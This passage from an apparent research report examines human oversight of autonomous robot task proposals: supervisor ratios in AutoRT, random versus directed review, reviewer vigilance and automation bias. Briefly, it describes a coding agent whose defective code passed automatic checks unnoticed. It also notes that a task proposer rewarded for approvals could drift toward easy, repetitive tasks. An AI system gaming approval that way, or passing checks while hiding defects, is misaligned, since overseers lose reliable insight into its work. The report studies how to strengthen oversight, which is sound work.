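| Auditing | The record of many tasks | Repetition, or tasks that become too easy | Harm, until after it has happened |

A person who approves tasks one at a time can miss repetition, as an automatic filter does, because the hundredth request to pick up a cup looks as harmless as the first. If five people shared the approvals equally, each would see about 20 of those hundred requests. Showing the number of earlier attempts next to each task would let reviewers catch repetition with almost no extra work.

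People supervising a robot may not notice when it repeats itself. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnel maps. In three maps the robot got stuck, and intervention generally helped. In the fourth, it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of taking a shorter, unexplored one, and only a few participants noticed and corrected this. However, the mistake came late, and each simulation ended when the participant intervened, so some people may never have seen it.

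### AutoRT's supervisors

AutoRT combined human supervision of the robots with a limited form of task approval. Ahn and colleagues let one person supervise up to eight stationary robots but only three to five mobile ones, because the stationary robots moved less. Every robot had to be within line of sight of a supervisor, who could press its emergency-stop button, unless a barricade closed off the workspace.

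A supervisor can have a robot in view without watching it. A person who divided their attention equally between five robots would watch each one for 12 seconds a minute. AutoRT's supervisors also had to demonstrate tasks. Ahn and colleagues wanted teleoperation to be at least as productive as with one person per robot, even if the autonomous robots got help less often. While demonstrating a task, a supervisor probably had little attention left for the other robots.

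Before each demonstration, the operator checked that the proposed task made sense. Ahn and colleagues explain that this took little extra effort because the operator was already there to give the demonstration. They describe no such check for tasks that the script or RT-2 carried out. The script needed nobody to start it, which is probably why its tasks did not get the same check. Demonstrations were 4% of AutoRT's episodes, so for the other 96% the automatic filter was apparently the last check before the robot moved.

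This was not unreasonable, since every unsuitable task that passed the filter in the 259-task audit was meant for a teleoperator. But a person, unlike the filter, could have seen hazards in the scene that the task's wording left out.

Reading all 73,293 of the fleet's scripted tasks, at an assumed ten seconds each, would have taken about 204 hours, or roughly an hour and a half per working day over seven months. The interruptions would have been a bigger problem, because each robot would have had to wait for an answer from someone who was busy with another robot.

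### Random and directed review

Reviewing only a sample of tasks saves time but misses most hazards. Suppose a filter accepts 1,000 tasks and 6.5% of them are unsuitable, the rate in AutoRT's audit. If a person reviews a random 10%, the expected number of unsuitable tasks found is

1,000 × 0.065 × 0.10 = 6.5

If the reviewer recognises every unsuitable task in the sample, they find about six or seven of the 65, and the other 58 or 59 go to the robot. Some of the 65 may be impossible rather than dangerous, as in AutoRT's audit. If only one task in the thousand were seriously dangerous, the review would have a 10% chance of including it.

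Random review is much better at measuring the mix of tasks than at finding hazards. If 60% of 1,000 proposed tasks were picking tasks, a random sample of 100 would usually estimate that share to within about ten percentage points. A small audit can therefore reveal heavy repetition even though it misses nine out of ten hazards. Software can count the verbs in the whole record, but a person may still have to judge whether two differently worded tasks gave the robot the same practice.

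To find more hazards with the same effort, a developer can direct reviewers to tasks with new objects, new actions or borderline filter decisions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tasks have one of these warning signs, and that they include 39 of the 65 unsuitable tasks. The reviewer still checks 100 tasks:

| Tasks reviewed | Unsuitable tasks found, on average |
|---|---|
| 100 at random | 6.5 |
| All 100 with a warning sign | 39 |
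| 80 with a warning sign and 20 of the others | 32 |

The advantage depends on the warning signs being related to suitability. If they were unrelated, directed review would find the same 6.5 as random review.

Directed review can also miss familiar objects in dangerous conditions, such as a mug just filled with boiling water. It misses tasks that the filter misclassifies with high confidence. It is particularly bad at finding repetition, because a task the robot has done a hundred times involves no new object or action, and the filter is unlikely to be uncertain about it.

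The third option in the table finds about seven fewer unsuitable tasks but provides some information about the tasks without warning signs. Twenty tasks are too few to judge a single batch, since in this example they would include at least one unsuitable task only 44% of the time. Over ten batches, the 200 tasks would include about six unsuitable ones, enough to show that the warning signs miss some.

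### How well people supervise robots

Supervision often competes with other work. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people, mostly novices, each supervise a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. The participants also had to verify the robot's labels for objects in its camera images, and they reported difficulty dividing their attention. The researchers compared three arrangements in ten-minute sessions:

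| Alerts to the supervisor | Area explored | Alerts per session | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 569 m² | – | 51.5 |
| Simple rule | 596 m² | 17.0 | 43.8 |
| Learned policy | 678 m² | 10.7 | 39.5 |

The learned policy tended to ask for help when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be useful. The simple rule included an alert for a form of repetition, calling the supervisor if the explored area had not grown for ten seconds. A robot choosing its own practice could similarly alert someone if its last 50 tasks had included no new pairing of object and action. However, the study measured exploration, not accidents, and a robot can only raise an alert about a problem it detects.

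Dull practice may also make supervisors less attentive. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) tracked the gaze of 12 people watching recordings of two robots side by side. Participants concentrated on a few of the six camera views. Precise gripper movements drew their gaze from one robot to the other more than driving or idling did, relative to how often each occurred. Some participants realised afterwards that they had stopped paying attention when a scene became predictable. The study is weak evidence about attention over a whole shift, because the session lasted only eight minutes and participants were asked to talk aloud to keep them engaged.

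Stronger evidence about missed errors comes from a study of programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Someone approving robot tasks that have already passed a filter is in a similar position.

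A visible failure seemed to make the participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If vigilance fades this quickly, a good filter makes the reviewer's job harder, because most of the tasks it passes are fine.

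Participants resolved 51% of the hidden defects in the second half of the experiment, up from 28% in the first. They had seen their earlier results by then, which may explain the improvement, but practice could also explain it. A developer could try something similar by hiding known bad tasks in the review queue and telling reviewers which ones they missed. The robot would never receive the planted tasks.

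### Over-trust in automated recommendations

A reviewer may also accept a task because the filter did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. In an experiment it cites with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that lets reviewers accept a task with one click but requires a written reason to reject it would likewise discourage them from correcting the filter's mistakes.

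People can continue to over-trust a robot even when they suspect a fault. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot, participants tended to follow the robot's recommendation when it contradicted a person's memory, and many did so even if they thought the robot might be malfunctioning.

However, people don't always defer to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to discount correct advice. A reviewer with that tendency would reject too many good tasks. The experiment did not test whether people notice problems that a system fails to flag. Missing such a problem is the mistake that matters most when a filter has passed a dangerous task.

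Reviewers may catch more unsuitable tasks when they have expertise and a stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. This fits AutoRT's audit, in which the operators refused all 14 unsuitable tasks that the filter had accepted. The operators also had to carry out whatever they approved, which gave them a reason to read it properly. Someone approving a list of tasks for a robot to attempt later might be less careful.

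### Learning from rejected tasks

Ahn and colleagues suggest that operators' refusals could be used to improve task generation, but did not fine-tune their language model on them. If the audit was typical, the operators would have refused at least 200 tasks while collecting their 3,060 demonstrations. Those refusals would make a small but useful training set, because each marks a task that the filter wrongly accepted.

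RoboGene came closer to learning from reviewers by keeping a memory of human feedback, but the memory's separate effect on variety is unknown. SENSEI learned from GPT-4's judgements of what was interesting rather than from human ones. Neither result shows whether human rejections make a task proposer safer.

A model trained on reviewers' rejections might also learn the wrong lesson. If a reviewer rejects the hundredth cup pick because the robot has done enough of them, the model might learn that picking up cups is unacceptable. It might also learn to reject tasks that the current robot can't do but a better one could. Reviewers should therefore record whether a task is unsafe, impossible for the current robot or overused. Unsafe tasks can help train the filter, but overused tasks should only be limited temporarily.

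Rewarding a proposer for every approval could push it towards repetitive practice, because familiar, harmless tasks are the easiest to approve and approval does not detect repetition.

### The cost of keeping people involved

Supervision limits how many robots a team can run. At AutoRT's ratios, 20 mobile robots would need between four and seven supervisors. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots. One stays at a virtual-reality station and takes over robots remotely. The other walks the floor, resets scenes and uses a portable keyboard to mark robots for takeover. Unlike in AutoRT, neither person has to demonstrate and supervise at the same time, but the floor operator must watch up to twelve robots while resetting scenes.

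*A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that one operator can manage several robots and collect data much faster by intervening selectively. The speed of collection doesn't measure how many hazards the operator missed.

Robots may still need people on hand even if no one approves their tasks. *π*0.6* (2025), which describes a vision-language-action model that improves through practice, reports that the system still relies on people to judge results, intervene and reset the scene. If someone has to be there anyway, checking unfamiliar tasks adds relatively little work.

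PlayWorld restricted the robot's workspace and used mostly harmless objects, so the robot did not need constant supervision and a reviewer would have had few proposed tasks to reject. But these restrictions also limited what the robot could practise.

A developer could combine the two approaches by having a reviewer approve groups of tasks in advance. For example, the reviewer might allow up to 50 attempts at moving soft toys within a marked area overnight, and hold any task involving a new object or action for review in the morning. The approval would have to lapse if the scene changed, because the robot could knock over a glass that someone had left next to a toy.
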